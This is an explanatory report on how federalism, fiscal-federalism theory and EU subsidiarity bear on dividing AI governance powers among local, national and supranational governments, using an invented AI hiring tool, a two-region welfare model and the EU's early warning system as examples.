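# Federalism and subsidiarity in dividing AI governance powers between levels of government

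## Levels of government and the AI powers to be divided

Federalism divides governing authority between a common government and the smaller governments inside it, giving each final authority over some matters. Da Silva, writing in the *Journal of Social Philosophy*, sums it up as the question of "who can decide what when". For artificial intelligence, that question is open almost everywhere because governments at every level have started to act at once. Rubenstein, in *Federalism & Algorithms*, named the American version "AI federalism" and observed that federal and state institutions were settling the same tradeoffs differently. Kohler (2025), in *Technology Federalism*, described US states as "regulators of first resort" on AI, acting where Congress was slow. In Europe, the main rules came from the European Union rather than its member states. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 and amended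 it in July 2026.

### One hiring tool, ten governments

In an invented but ordinary case, an American company trains an AI model in a data centre in Ohio. A software firm in Toronto builds a program on top of the model to sort job applications. A logistics company in Munich buys the program and lets it decide which applicants get an interview.

The American company's product is a general-purpose AI model, the AI Act's term for a model that can perform many different tasks and fit into many products. Training it takes a great deal of compute, the processing capacity used to train or run a model. Engineers often measure compute in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs on numbers in scientific notation.

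A developer builds an AI model or system, and a deployer uses it on or for other people. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which contains the AI Act's definitions, uses the word "provider" for the developer and includes anyone who has a system built and sells it under their own name. So the example has two developers (the American company for the model, the Toronto firm for the tool) and one deployer, the Munich employer. If the employer were the city of Munich itself, it would still be a deployer, because the definition includes public authorities.

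Ten governments have some authority over this tool, not counting any international body. They are Munich, Bavaria, Germany and the European Union; Toronto, Ontario and Canada; and the Ohio municipality where the data centre stands, the state of Ohio and the United States.

### Federations, confederations and unitary states

The powers of those ten governments depend first on the kind of state they belong to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Federalism* (2003) defines a federation as a state whose constitution typically divides power by territory between member units and a common government, with neither side able to change the division alone. Citizens elect both levels of government, and both act on them directly. A unitary state may also give its regions and cities considerable authority, but the central legislature can usually take it back at will. The United States, Canada and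 Germany are federations, while France is a unitary state.

The practical difference is how long an assignment of power lasts. Suppose a unitary state lets its cities write their own rules for hiring software and then regrets it. An ordinary statute ends the arrangement. In a federation the centre may need the consent of the units, or a friendly court. (Courts are friendly fairly often. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that federal-level courts, when they settle disputes over who has final authority, tend to let some centralization through.)

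A confederation has a weaker centre than a federation. Typically, its members may leave and can veto many decisions, and the centre has only the authority they delegate to it. The centre's decisions bind member governments but not citizens directly, and it has no taxes or elections of its own.

The European Union does not fit neatly into any of these categories. Many scholars would call it a confederation with several federal features, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Its members can leave, as the United Kingdom did in 2020. But the AI Act puts duties on the Munich employer directly, without requiring a German statute, as a federal law would in a federation.

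### Exclusive, shared and residual competence

Competence is the legal authority of a level of government to act in a particular field. American writers call it "power". The EU treaties classify competences more explicitly than most constitutions do, so they are a convenient place to learn the terms.

Only one level of government may legislate where a competence is exclusive. The Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, under the title *Categories and Areas of Union Competence*, gives the Union exclusive competence over the customs union and trade policy, so Germany cannot set its own tariff on imported AI chips.

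Where a competence is shared, both the Union and its member states may legislate, but member states may do so only to the extent that the Union has not. They regain the power to legislate if the Union stops exercising its own. The internal market, consumer protection and parts of social policy are all shared competences, and the hiring tool touches each of them. *Protocol (No 25) on the Exercise of Shared Competence* limits the restriction on member states to the elements governed by the Union act, rather than the whole area. An EU law on testing CV-sorting software would therefore leave Germany free, in principle, to legislate on how much notice an employer must give before an interview.

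Residual competence is authority over whatever the founding document does not assign to any level of government. The people who drafted these documents did not have AI in mind, so the level that holds residual competence starts with much of the authority over AI.

The treaties also give the Union a weaker power, usually called supporting competence, in areas that include education and industry. The Union may fund and coordinate what member states do in these areas but may not harmonise their laws. For example, it could pay for courses that teach recruiters to question a program's ranking of applicants, but it could not use this competence to impose one curriculum on every vocational school.

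### The United States and the European Union compared

In the United States, the federal government has only the powers that the Constitution lists, and the states keep the rest. Chief Justice John Roberts explained this in a 2012 ruling on health-insurance reform, which Open Casebook's *NFIB v. Sebelius (2012)* reprints. States need no constitutional permission to act. They have a general authority to govern, called the "police power", which they use to punish street crime, run schools and zone land. The federal list is short, but some of the powers on it are broad. Congress may regulate commerce among the states, and the Supreme Court has applied that power even to a farmer growing wheat for his own use, so a federal law on hiring software sold across state lines would be a familiar use of it. But Roberts concluded that the commerce power did not let Congress require most Americans to carry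 health insurance, because it could not force people into a market they had stayed out of. He still upheld the payment that the law charged people for going without insurance, because Congress could impose it as a tax.

The European Union has only the competences that its treaties confer on it. Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union (*Common Provisions*) leaves all other competences with the member states and applies a test of subsidiarity when the Union uses competences that are not exclusive. Article 4 (*Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union*) requires the Union to respect regional and local self-government and makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. The Union regulates hiring software, which does not appear in the treaties, as part of the internal market, a shared competence.

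On paper these systems are similar, since each gives the centre a limited list of powers and leaves the rest to the members. They differ in what the centre can require of its members once it has made a rule, and that difference is visible only when "power over AI" is broken down into specific powers.

### Making the rule, enforcing it, paying for it, providing the service

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview of the law, lists CV-sorting software for recruitment among "high-risk" uses, those that can seriously threaten health, safety or fundamental rights. High-risk status creates duties for the Toronto firm as well as the Munich employer because the Act, as the law firm Cooley notes, applies to companies anywhere in the world that place AI on the EU market.

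National authorities do most of the enforcement under the Act. They handle market surveillance, so German officials would inspect the hiring tool under a rule that Germany did not write alone. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and the 2026 amendments enlarged its enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

Splitting the rule from its enforcement has already had a cost. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law, blame a heavier compliance burden than expected on late technical standards and on the slow creation of national bodies to govern the Act and assess conformity with it. The Union postponed the high-risk duties for employment tools from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the law firm Garrigues reports. In December 2026, then, the rule for the hiring tool exists and the duties do not yet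 bind. (Some prohibitions do. If the Munich employer added a feature that read its workers' emotions from their faces, it would run into a ban on emotion recognition in workplaces that took effect in February 2025.)

Congress could not copy the European arrangement, because the Supreme Court has held since *New York v. United States* in 1992 that Congress may not "commandeer" the states. The Constitution Annotated's *Tenth Amendment Rights Reserved to the States and the People* (2022) describes commandeering as directly compelling states to enact or enforce a federal regulatory programme. A federal law on hiring tools would therefore need federal inspectors, or states that volunteered to enforce it.

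Funding is a power in its own right because states often agree to do things in return for money. Congress once made a drinking age of 21 a condition of federal highway grants, and the Supreme Court allowed it. Congress could pay states to audit hiring software in the same way. But states must have a real choice to refuse. The 2012 case also concerned Medicaid, the health programme for poorer Americans, whose federal funds made up more than a tenth of most states' revenue. Congress had threatened to withdraw all of that money from any state that declined to expand the programme. Roberts called the threat "a gun to the head" and ruled it unconstitutional.

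Provision means that a government runs the service itself. A public employment office might use the Toronto program to match job seekers with vacancies. A regulator might run what the AI Act calls a regulatory sandbox, where developers test a system under supervision for a limited time. Providing such services is separate from having authority over private employers, and a government may do one without the other.

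### What there is to govern

The other way to divide these powers is by what they govern. In *The Obstruction Doctrine*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Frazier (2026) argues that AI policy includes issues that need national attention, issues that belong to the states alone and issues open to both. One can doubt where he draws the lines and still accept that "AI" is too broad a category to assign to a single level of government.

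Chips are physical goods that cross borders, so customs and trade law apply to them. Data centres are fixed in place and need a great deal of electricity, as well as land, which local or state governments zone. The Regulatory Review's *A New State and Federal Compact for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats data centres as a separate cluster of issues, closer to railroads and power grids than to software.

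During training, the developer fits the model to data. This happens in particular buildings and uses compute that a regulator can count, sometimes before anyone knows what the finished model can do. In this example, Ohio and the United States can regulate training most directly. The EU's authority begins later, because the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models still in research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

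Release makes a model or tool available to others, and deployment puts it to use on people. Unlike the earlier stages, these are within reach of authorities where the tool is used. The applicants are in or near Munich, so German and European authorities can easily reach the employer, and they can reach the Toronto firm because it wants to sell there.

A government needs less legal authority for its own use of AI than for any of these, because an employer can generally decide how it hires. Taxation is another separate power. Roberts noted in the 2012 case that Congress may tax an activity it cannot authorise or forbid, so a government might tax the hiring tool without being able to regulate it.

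The table shows roughly what each level could legally do about the hiring tool, though higher law may narrow those options. For instance, federal law can preempt laws that Ohio enacts.

| Government | What it has a hold on | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| City of Munich | Its own hiring and purchasing | Refuse the tool for city jobs, or buy it on conditions; help local applicants challenge results |
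| Bavaria | State employees, state-funded bodies | Set terms for public employers; pay for audits |
| Germany | Employers and workers on its territory | Staff the authorities that enforce the AI Act; legislate on hiring where EU law leaves space; tax the employer |
| European Union | Anyone who places AI on its market | Set duties for both developers and the deployer; supervise the model; ban particular uses |
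| Toronto, Ontario and Canada | The software firm | Require testing or disclosure before sale; fund research; tax profits |
| Ohio and its municipalities | The data centre and its site | Grant or refuse building permission; set safety duties for training; tax the property |
| United States | Interstate and foreign commerce, federal taxes | Regulate training and sale; restrict exports of chips or models; tax the developer |
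| International bodies | Their member governments | Agree common tests or limits, which governments then put into law |

No row of the table covers the whole tool. A rejected applicant lives in Munich, which has no authority over how the model learned to rank her. Ohio could halt the training run, but its officials have little reason to consider her.

### Three ways of asking who should decide

Fiscal federalism is the branch of public economics that studies which functions and taxes suit central or local governments. Its best-known result is Wallace Oates's decentralization theorem. For the hiring tool, the question is how who benefits and who bears the burden would differ if Munich set the rule rather than Berlin or Brussels.

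Subsidiarity is the principle that a higher level of government should act only where lower levels cannot achieve the aim sufficiently and the higher level can do it better. Under this principle, the European Union should act on unfair hiring software only if Munich, Bavaria and Germany could not deal with it well enough alone and the Union would do better.

In polycentric governance, several decision centres act with some independence while adjusting to one another under shared rules. The question here is whether ten governments with power over the same tool can catch one another's mistakes without making it impossible to sell the tool or hold the employer accountable.

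## How spillovers and local preferences decide where a power belongs

Economists who study fiscal federalism start from a comparison. A country can let each region decide how much of a public service to provide, or its central government can provide the same amount everywhere. In 1972 the American economist Wallace Oates set out the conditions under which the regions' own choices do at least as well. This is his decentralization theorem, and Ponce-Rodríguez, Hankla and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Political Economy of Decentralization*, quote the original wording. Suppose that central provision saves no money and that no jurisdiction's provision affects people outside it. Welfare is then at least as high, and typically higher, when each jurisdiction gets its own Pareto-efficient level of the service than when all of them get "any single, uniform level of consumption". (A level is Pareto-efficient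 if no change to it would make someone better off without making someone else worse off.)

The proof is that each jurisdiction could choose for itself whatever uniform level the centre sets, at the same cost. If its government chooses well and picks a different level, its residents can't be worse off than under the uniform one.

The theorem needs four assumptions: no spillovers, no economies of scale, local governments that choose efficiently, and a central government that provides the same level of service everywhere. The last assumption is the oddest, since a central government could in principle give each region what it wants. Oates (2002) defended it on two grounds in *Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism*. A central agency has trouble finding out what people want in each place, and even a well-informed one faces political pressure to treat every place equally. He offered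 the theorem as a guideline rather than a firm principle, and he meant it to cover regulation as well as spending.

### Voting with one's feet

Oates built on a 1956 article by Charles Tiebout. In 1954 Paul Samuelson had argued that markets cannot provide public goods efficiently, because people gain by hiding what a good is worth to them and letting others pay. Tiebout replied that people reveal what they want by choosing where to live. *Reassessment of the Tiebout Model* (Boadway and Tremblay, 2010) lists his assumptions: households that move freely and take their incomes with them, many communities, a flat tax per head, and no benefits that cross borders. Under those conditions, people with similar tastes end up in the same community, which is now called Tiebout sorting.

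Boadway and Tremblay point out that Oates's theorem applies even when households cannot move, as long as preferences differ between places. This matters because moving is a clumsy way to choose a government. In *An Introduction to Decentralization Failure*, Breton imagines a woman who likes Laramie's services but dislikes Wyoming's. She finds a city and a province that suit her in Saskatchewan, but she prefers Washington's services to Ottawa's, so she probably stays in Laramie.

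Rhode and Strumpf (2001), in *Assessing the Importance of Tiebout Sorting*, used 140 years of American data to test whether people choose homes mainly for local services and taxes. They reasoned that if people do, communities should grow more different as moving gets cheaper. Moving became far cheaper between 1850 and 1990, but communities grew more alike. Across all counties outside Alaska, the coefficient of variation of local education spending per head (the standard deviation divided by the mean) fell from 0.66 in 1890 to 0.25 in 1992. Most of their proxies for residents' preferences, such as age, religion and presidential votes, also converged. They also cite a national housing survey in which only 5 percent of recent movers gave public services, including schools, as their main reason, while roughly half named either work or family and friends.

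Some other tests gave Tiebout's model more support. *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century* (Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart, 2024) reviews several of them. One found that incomes vary less within school districts in metropolitan areas with more districts, and another found that people moved into areas where toxic pollution had fallen. In a simulation in *Tiebout Sorting and Neighborhood Stratification* (Bayer and McMillan, 2012), cheaper commuting increased segregation by race and education, which seems to be the opposite of Rhode and Strumpf's result.

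Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a community. Bayer and McMillan modelled neighbourhoods. Rhode and Strumpf accept that neighbourhoods are segregated, but most of that segregation occurs within municipalities, where everyone gets roughly the same services. So people do sort, but this does not reliably give a city government voters who agree with each other. Breton makes a similar point about size, doubting that the people of Toronto, with more than 120 ethnic groups, are more alike than those of Prince Edward Island and Newfoundland. A local rule on AI can fit local opinion only to the extent that opinion differs more between places than within them.

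### Matching the border to the benefit

When a town builds a park, people from the next town use it too. The town's voters count only their own benefit, so the town builds too few parks. One remedy is to give the decision to a government whose territory contains everyone affected. Oates used "perfect correspondence" for a jurisdiction that contains exactly the people who consume a good. ACIR (1987), an American federal commission on relations between governments, applied a similar idea, "fiscal equivalence", to roads, arguing that an area's drivers should pay for roads that benefit only that area.

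Each good reaches a different area, so matching governments' territories perfectly to the reach of goods would require a separate government for almost every service. Mancur Olson accepted much of this in his 1969 analysis and concluded that there is a case for every type of institution from the smallest local government to the international organisation (summarised in Clemens and Veuger, 2023, *Intergovernmental Grants and Policy Competition*). Oates settled for a working rule of using the lowest level of government whose territory includes both the benefits and the costs.

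Economies of scale can favor giving a power to a higher level of government even when nothing spills over, because a large government may do the job more cheaply per person. Breton's example is tax collection. For regulation, the saving comes mostly from fixed costs. Officials have to learn how a technology works and devise a test for it only once, however many people the test will protect. But small governments can share a laboratory and still decide separately what to do with its results, which weakens the case for centralizing. *On the Optimal Allocation of Responsibilities* raises the possibility that intermediate governments balance local responsiveness with economies of scale, and notes that most economic models contain only two levels.

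### Two regions and one rule

A small example shows how these considerations trade off. Two regions each choose how strict to make a rule. Call the strictness *z*. Region *i*'s welfare is

*a*ᵢ[(1 − *k*)*z*ᵢ + *k* *z*ⱼ] − *z*ᵢ²/2

Here *a* measures how much a region values protection, with *a* = 4 in region 1 and *a* = 2 in region 2. The spillover *k* is the weight of the other region's rule in protecting this region's residents. It runs from 0, where only the home rule matters, to 0.5, where both rules matter equally. The last term is the cost of the rule, which rises faster as the rule gets stricter.

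If the regions choose separately, each tightens its rule until the extra cost, *z*ᵢ, equals the extra benefit to its own residents, *a*ᵢ(1 − *k*). The two regions' total welfare is then 10 − 4*k* − 6*k*². If the centre must set one rule for both, total welfare is 6*z* − *z*², which reaches its maximum of 9 at *z* = 3, whatever the spillover.

With no spillover, the regions choose 4 and 2, and local choice scores 10 against 9 for a single rule of 3. The single rule is too loose for region 1 and too strict for region 2, so each loses half a point. As *k* rises, each region ignores more of the benefits of its own rule because they go to its neighbor. The two arrangements score the same when *k* is about 0.19, and above that the uniform rule scores higher.

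| Spillover *k* | Regions choose separately | One uniform rule | Centre sets a different rule for each region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 9.00 | 10.00 |
| 0.1 | 9.54 | 9.00 | 9.64 |
| 0.2 | 8.96 | 9.00 | 9.36 |
| 0.5 | 6.50 | 9.00 | 9.00 |

The crossing point of 0.19 depends on how much the regions disagree. If they disagreed more, with *a* at 5 and 1, local choice would be better until *k* reached about 0.26. If they agreed completely, any spillover would make central control better. Economies of scale also favour the centre, which needs only one rulebook. If writing and enforcing each rulebook takes away half a point, the crossing falls from 0.19 to about 0.11. Banzhaf and Chupp studied the same trade-off for American air pollution in *Heterogeneous Harm vs. Spatial Spillovers*. They found that the choice depends crucially on how the cost of cutting pollution rises as regulators demand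 more.

The last column gives the results when the centre can set a different rule for each region. If it knows what each region wants, it sets strictness at 4 − 2*k* in region 1 and 2 + 2*k* in region 2. At *k* = 0.2, the rules are 3.6 and 2.4 and the total is about 9.36, better than either alternative. The centre's total exceeds that of local choice by 10*k*², so it is never worse. The case for local choice in this example therefore depends entirely on assuming that the centre must set the same rule for both regions.

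A rule that raises the total can also leave one region worse off. At *k* = 0.2, the uniform rule beats local choice by only 0.04 in total, but region 1 gains 1.10 and region 2 loses 1.06. Even the tailored rules leave region 2 slightly worse off than it was on its own (2.40 against 2.56), because it now bears the burden of strictness that mostly benefits its neighbour. Its representatives would have good reason to vote against either arrangement.

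### Paying regions to count their neighbours

The central government can also leave the decision to the regions and subsidise their spending. Under a matching grant, it pays a fixed share of whatever a region spends for a given purpose. If that share equals the share of the benefit that goes to outsiders, the region will choose the efficient level by weighing only its own benefit and cost. In the example at *k* = 0.2, the central government would pay about 11 percent of region 1's costs and a third of region 2's. The regions would then choose 3.6 and 2.4 by themselves, and total welfare would again be 9.36. If they split the bill for the grants equally, region 2's welfare would be 2.52, nearly the same as at the start.

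Governments respond to matching grants. Clemens and Veuger report that American states spend substantially more per person on Medicaid when the federal government matches at a higher rate. But the right rate is hard to set. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research group, applied the spillover rule to roads and doubted that the benefits to outsiders could justify federal shares of 90 percent for interstate highways and 80 percent for other roads.

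Recipients also learn to relabel spending. Clemens and Veuger describe a case in Michigan, where a county nursing facility received $277 million in combined state and federal money under a programme for hospitals that serve the poor. The facility wired $271 million back to the state the same day.

Matching grants have a further limit for AI because they subsidise public spending, while much of the cost of a rule falls on the companies that must obey it. Washington could pay half the salaries of Ohio's AI inspectors, but that would not compensate Ohio if a developer built its data centre in Texas instead.

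### Must the centre treat everyone alike?

Breton thinks that Oates made central provision uniform by definition. Oates had written that a central government that copied what the regions would have chosen was already a federal system, so he used the word "centralized" only for uniform provision. Breton objects that real central governments vary their policies all the time. Canada's federal government regulates fisheries with different objectives on the Atlantic and Pacific coasts. The Canada Health Act imposes some common standards on provincial health programmes and leaves other features to the provinces. In France, a prefect, who represents the central government locally, can apply a national policy to suit local conditions.

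He adds that uniformity is not always a drawback, because citizens may prefer it. The right to a passport, for example, does not need to differ between provinces. For some questions about AI, such as whether the police may scan every face in a crowd, many people would probably say that the answer should not depend on where they live.

If the centre can tailor its rules, the case for local choice needs a different basis, and Besley and Coate (2003) look for one in politics in *Centralized versus decentralized provision of local public goods*. In their model, a legislature of locally elected members decides how much each district gets, and all districts share the cost, so each wants more for itself at the others' expense. If a bare majority controls the legislature, its districts get too much and the rest get too little, and nobody knows in advance who will be in the majority. If the members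 cooperate and look after every district, voters elect representatives who want more spending than the voters themselves do, and total spending becomes excessive.

Large spillovers reduce this conflict, because a district that benefits from its neighbour's services has less reason to underfund them. Besley and Coate therefore reach a conclusion close to Oates's (local choice for weak spillovers, central choice for strong ones) without assuming uniformity. Unlike Oates, they also find that local choice can be better even when districts have identical tastes, if the spillover is small, because a legislature can misallocate money among identical districts too.

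A central legislature that distributes AI research centres or subsidised compute among districts has the problem that Besley and Coate describe. A prohibition that binds every developer equally gives legislators much less to divide among their districts, so Besley and Coate's argument is weaker there, and the older concern that central rules fit local preferences badly is stronger.

### Spillovers that do not favour the centre

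A larger spillover can sometimes strengthen the case for local choice, contrary to what the two-region example suggests. Koethenbuerger (2007), in *Revisiting the "Decentralization Theorem"*, shows this with a model in which each region benefits from its own spending plus a fraction of its neighbour's. When that fraction rises, people gain more under whichever arrangement spends more in total, which is usually the centralized one. But if the spillover is small and demand is elastic enough, a region that strongly values the good may spend so much on its own that the regions together outspend a uniform centre. In one case that fits his formulas, two regions have preference weights of 7 and 2 and no spillover yet. Separately they spend 49 and 4 units, or 53 in total, while a uniform centre would spend 20.25 in each, or 40.5 in total. Adding a small spillover then increases the advantage of local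 choice.

This happens only where local choice was already the better option. Koethenbuerger proves that, in his model, the better option switches at most once as the spillover grows, so the practical advice still holds. But a rise in the spillover does not always strengthen the case for central control.

*Think Locally, Act Locally* (Ogawa and Wildasin, 2007; final version 2009) presents a model in which local governments tax polluting capital efficiently without coordinating, though economists would expect them to tax it too little. Capital, such as a factory, pollutes the place where it operates and does a fraction β of the same damage everywhere else. Each government sets its tax to protect its own residents. But a factory that leaves reopens elsewhere, and a fraction β of its damage comes back, an effect the paper calls a "spillback". A government that takes this into account sets its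 tax at 1 − β times the harm the factory does to local residents. With β = 1, as for carbon dioxide, the tax falls to zero, and the outcome is still efficient.

The result holds because the total amount of capital is fixed. If damage spreads evenly over the world, moving factories cannot reduce it, and a tax that moved them would only put them in less productive places. The result also requires each unit of capital to do the same damage wherever it operates, which Ogawa and Wildasin acknowledge may not be true. Agrawal and colleagues regard this finding, and a related one in which regions pay each other voluntarily, as perhaps idiosyncratic exceptions to the general view that spillovers cause inefficiency.

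The assumption of a fixed total needs careful checking when Ogawa and Wildasin's reasoning is applied to AI. If one state's restrictions only pushed the same training runs into another state, their reasoning would apply fairly well, and a national government that could also only move them around would have nothing to add. But people who propose limits on training usually want less dangerous training in the world, or safer training. Ogawa and Wildasin's efficient planner can't achieve that, because they hold the total constant for the planner too.

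Political parties offer another way to deal with spillovers. Ponce-Rodríguez and colleagues argue that elected local governments will take their neighbours into account if national party leaders control who may run for local office, since those leaders want votes everywhere. Their data on education and health in 135 countries over 30 years support combining local elections with centralized parties. This suggests that the same division of powers could work better in one federation than in another. The United States has strong elected state governments but lacks centralized parties of this kind, because it chooses candidates in primaries.

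### A training limit, a hiring rule and an AI tutor

Ideally, governments would decide where to place a power over AI by measuring the spillovers between regions, the savings from doing the job once instead of separately in each region, and how much regions differ in what they want. Economists have documented spillovers for some older problems, such as river pollution. The ratings below for AI powers are guesses based on how the technology works, except where a measurement is named.

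Suppose Ohio considers limiting the compute a developer may use in a single training run without passing safety tests. Once the developer releases the model, people can use or misuse it anywhere. If a dangerous model harmed everyone in the world equally, Ohio would bear about 0.15 percent of the harm and the United States about 4 percent. These shares rest on solid population figures, but the equal spread is a guess. Even so, the harm would have to be extremely uneven for Ohio's share to be large. Ohio would also bear a good part of the limit's cost, in lost construction and property tax.

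Economies of scale are probably large too, because testing an advanced model takes scarce specialists and a lot of compute, and fifty states would be competing for the same people. Ohioans and Californians may well feel differently about the risk, but a state can't easily act on that difference, because it can't choose its own level of exposure to a model that the whole world can use. Koethenbuerger notes in passing that a pure public good is uniform by nature, so its uniformity isn't a failing of central government.

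A matching grant would not justify leaving this decision to Ohio. Even counting only the benefits to Americans, the federal government would have to cover more than 95 percent of Ohio's costs, and at that share it might as well make the decision itself. If these guesses are right, the power belongs at least at the national level. Even then, most of the benefit would go to people in other countries, and the outcome may depend on the least careful country.

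States, however, do not always relax their rules when they get the chance. Oates reviewed studies of the 1980s, when the federal government handed some environmental management to the states, and none of these studies found a fall in spending on pollution control or in environmental quality. But voters in a state that tolerates dirty air breathe some of it themselves, so their stake is much larger than Ohio's 0.15 percent.

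The hiring tool in Munich is a closer call. Most applicants live within reach of the job, so most of the benefit of a fair process stays in the region, but some goes to people elsewhere. The survey that Rhode and Strumpf cite shows that work is a common reason for moving, and an applicant from Hamburg has no vote in Munich. The survey can't give us a value for *k*. If *k* were 0.1, local choice would lead by 0.54 in the two-region example, and a duplicated cost of more than 0.54 would reverse the result.

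So where a power belongs depends on the fixed costs, which differ between parts of the same rule. Checking whether the Toronto firm's program ranks women below equally qualified men takes expertise, and much of the work is the same in every country. The European Union partly blamed the slow creation of national bodies for the delay to its high-risk duties. This hints that the expertise is scarce, though it doesn't measure the cost. Deciding how much notice an applicant should get, or whether a works council has a say, takes little technical work, and countries with different traditions of labour relations probably want different answers.

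That suggests setting common tests at the European level and the terms of use nationally or below. This fits Breton's view of shared powers, in which governments divide authority over a field rather than whole policies. But a program may behave differently with Bavarian applicants than with Portuguese ones, so local authorities would need the right to run their own checks and report the results to higher levels.

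AI tutoring in schools has the strongest case for local control. A tutor has to work in the language of instruction and follow the curriculum, and parents disagree about how long a child should spend talking to a machine. This report has no direct measure of how much those preferences vary between districts, so it uses spending as a rough substitute. American counties still differed in education spending in 1992 (Rhode and Strumpf report a figure of 0.25), though much less than a century earlier. Some of the remaining variation must reflect income rather than preference.

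The benefits of schooling spill over slowly. A child who learns more arithmetic in Toledo may use it in Chicago twenty years later, and Toledo's taxpayers get nothing for that. Clemens and Veuger cite evidence that differences in school spending predict pupils' later education and success at work, so the benefit is real. Any estimate of how much of it leaves the district, or how much an AI tutor would add, is a guess. The economies of scale come mainly from testing whether a tutor works, because a good trial is expensive and every school that teaches the same material can use its results.

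A central government can pay for such trials and publish them without choosing anyone's software. It can also help poorer districts buy what they choose, and school finance offers evidence on how to do so. Clemens and Veuger report that reforms that took money back from high-spending districts lowered overall school spending, while reforms that gave poor districts larger grants, without changing what an extra dollar of schooling cost rich districts, increased it.

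## Subsidiarity and its weak enforcement in European Union law

Economists would give a power to a higher level of government when spillovers or economies of scale outweigh the loss of local choice. Subsidiarity can lead to the same answer, but it began as a claim about justice. In his 1931 encyclical *Quadragesimo Anno*, Pope Pius XI called it an injustice for a larger association to take over what smaller ones can do for themselves. On this view, a state that takes over a town's schools wrongs the town if the town could have run them, even if the pupils learn just as much.

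The word "subsidiarity" comes from the Latin *subsidium*, meaning help. The principle requires a higher body to leave capable smaller bodies alone and to help those that cannot cope, without absorbing them. If a town's officials cannot test the AI software they buy, the state should lend them someone who can, but the town should still choose the software.

Pius XI had workers' and professional associations in mind as well as governments, and the Church still applies subsidiarity this broadly. *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on AI that two Vatican offices published in January 2025, asks users, families, companies, governments and international organisations to work at their proper levels so that AI serves everyone. It does not assign particular powers to any of them.

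The European version is narrower. According to *The principle of subsidiarity*, a guide by the European Parliament, the Parliament proposed in 1984 that the Community (the Union's forerunner) should take on only tasks that states could carry out more effectively together than separately. The Single European Act of 1986 applied a similar criterion to environmental policy without naming the principle. The Maastricht Treaty, signed in 1992, named the principle in EU law and gave it a general role. By then, the principle no longer referred to families, trade unions or injustice, and only compared how well two levels of government would do a job.

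### What Article 5(3) requires

Article 5(3) of the Treaty on European Union, which the European Parliament quotes in *Application of the Treaty provisions related to the principles of subsidiarity* (2025), sets three conditions for Union action. The area must fall outside the Union's exclusive competence, member states must be unable to achieve the action's aims sufficiently, and the Union must be able to achieve them better "by reason of the scale or effects of the proposed action".

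A tariff on AI chips therefore never reaches this test, but a law on hiring software does.

Officials assessing whether member states can cope must consider regional and local action as well as national action. Even if action at all of those levels would fall short, the Union must also show that it would do better. For example, if no country could find enough people to audit hiring software, the Union would have to show that it could find them or would need fewer. The words "scale" and "effects" correspond roughly to what economists call economies of scale and spillovers.

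"Sufficiently" is harder to define, because the article sets no threshold and leaves open how many member states must fall short. If Germany could regulate hiring software well and Malta could not, Pius XI's two demands would suggest leaving Germany alone and helping Malta, but the Union normally passes one law for both.

Subsidiarity also differs from conferral, which determines whether the Union has any competence, and from proportionality, which under Article 5(4) limits a measure to what its aim requires. The Court of Justice of the European Union makes the final ruling on all three, and it has been more willing to enforce proportionality than subsidiarity.

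### How national parliaments can object

The Lisbon Treaty, in force since 2009, gave national parliaments a way to enforce subsidiarity before a law is adopted. Protocol No 2, an annex to the treaties, sets out this "early warning system". When the Commission proposes a law outside the Union's exclusive competence, any chamber of a national parliament that thinks the draft breaches subsidiarity has eight weeks to send a "reasoned opinion" explaining why.

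Each national parliament has two votes, one for each chamber if it has two. With 27 member states, that makes 54 votes. Objections worth a third of them, or 18, trigger a "yellow card", though a quarter is enough for drafts on police cooperation and criminal justice. The Commission must then review its draft and give reasons for keeping, amending or withdrawing it.

An orange card requires a majority of the votes, at least 28, and applies only under the ordinary legislative procedure. If the Commission keeps its draft anyway, the objection goes to the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote. The Council can reject the proposal for breaching subsidiarity if 55 percent of its members agree, and the Parliament can do so by a majority of votes cast. National parliaments have never used the orange card, and neither card lets them veto a proposal.

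After the Union adopts a law, a member state can ask the Court to annul it, either on its own behalf or on behalf of its parliament. The Committee of the Regions, which represents local and regional authorities, can also challenge laws on which the treaties require it to be consulted.

Eight weeks gives a national parliamentary committee little time to read a proposal, decide that it goes too far and persuade colleagues in a dozen other capitals. In 2024 a conference of the parliaments' EU committees asked for ten weeks and a yellow-card threshold of one quarter. The European Parliament wants twelve weeks.

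### Three yellow cards

Parliaments have reached the threshold three times. Twelve of 40 chambers objected in May 2012 to Monti II, a proposal on the right to strike where it conflicts with companies' freedom to operate across borders. The Commission withdrew the proposal but denied that it breached subsidiarity.

In October 2013, 14 parliamentary chambers from 11 countries objected to the next proposal, for a European Public Prosecutor's Office. The Commission kept the proposal. In 2017, 20 member states went ahead under "enhanced cooperation", which allows a group of countries to act without the rest. The Netherlands joined them even though its parliament had objected. *Subsidiarity Ex Ante and Ex Post* (Huysmans, van den Brink and van Gruisen, 2023) suggests that it may have done so because opinion there had shifted.

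In May 2016, 14 parliamentary chambers from 11 countries objected that proposed rules on posted workers, whom an employer sends to another member state for a limited period, breached subsidiarity. The Commission replied that posting workers abroad is transnational by definition, and the Union adopted the rules in 2018. Poland and Hungary challenged them in court and lost. Neither government argued that the rules breached subsidiarity, although both countries' parliaments had done so in 2016.

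### The record in court

Huysmans and colleagues compared national parliaments' objections to EU proposals before adoption with governments' court challenges afterwards. For 2010 to 2020, they counted 440 objections across 28 countries, recording one each time at least one chamber of a country's parliament sent a reasoned opinion on a proposal. They found 18 court cases related to subsidiarity over the same years. Member states seeking annulment brought nine of them, and the rest came from companies, individuals and national courts. The Court did not annul any measure for breach of subsidiarity.

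Even nine is a generous count, since it includes the dispute over posted workers. States also tend to plead several grounds in the hope that one succeeds. The European Parliament, counting more narrowly, found only two court proceedings that grew out of the early warning system, and both were unsuccessful.

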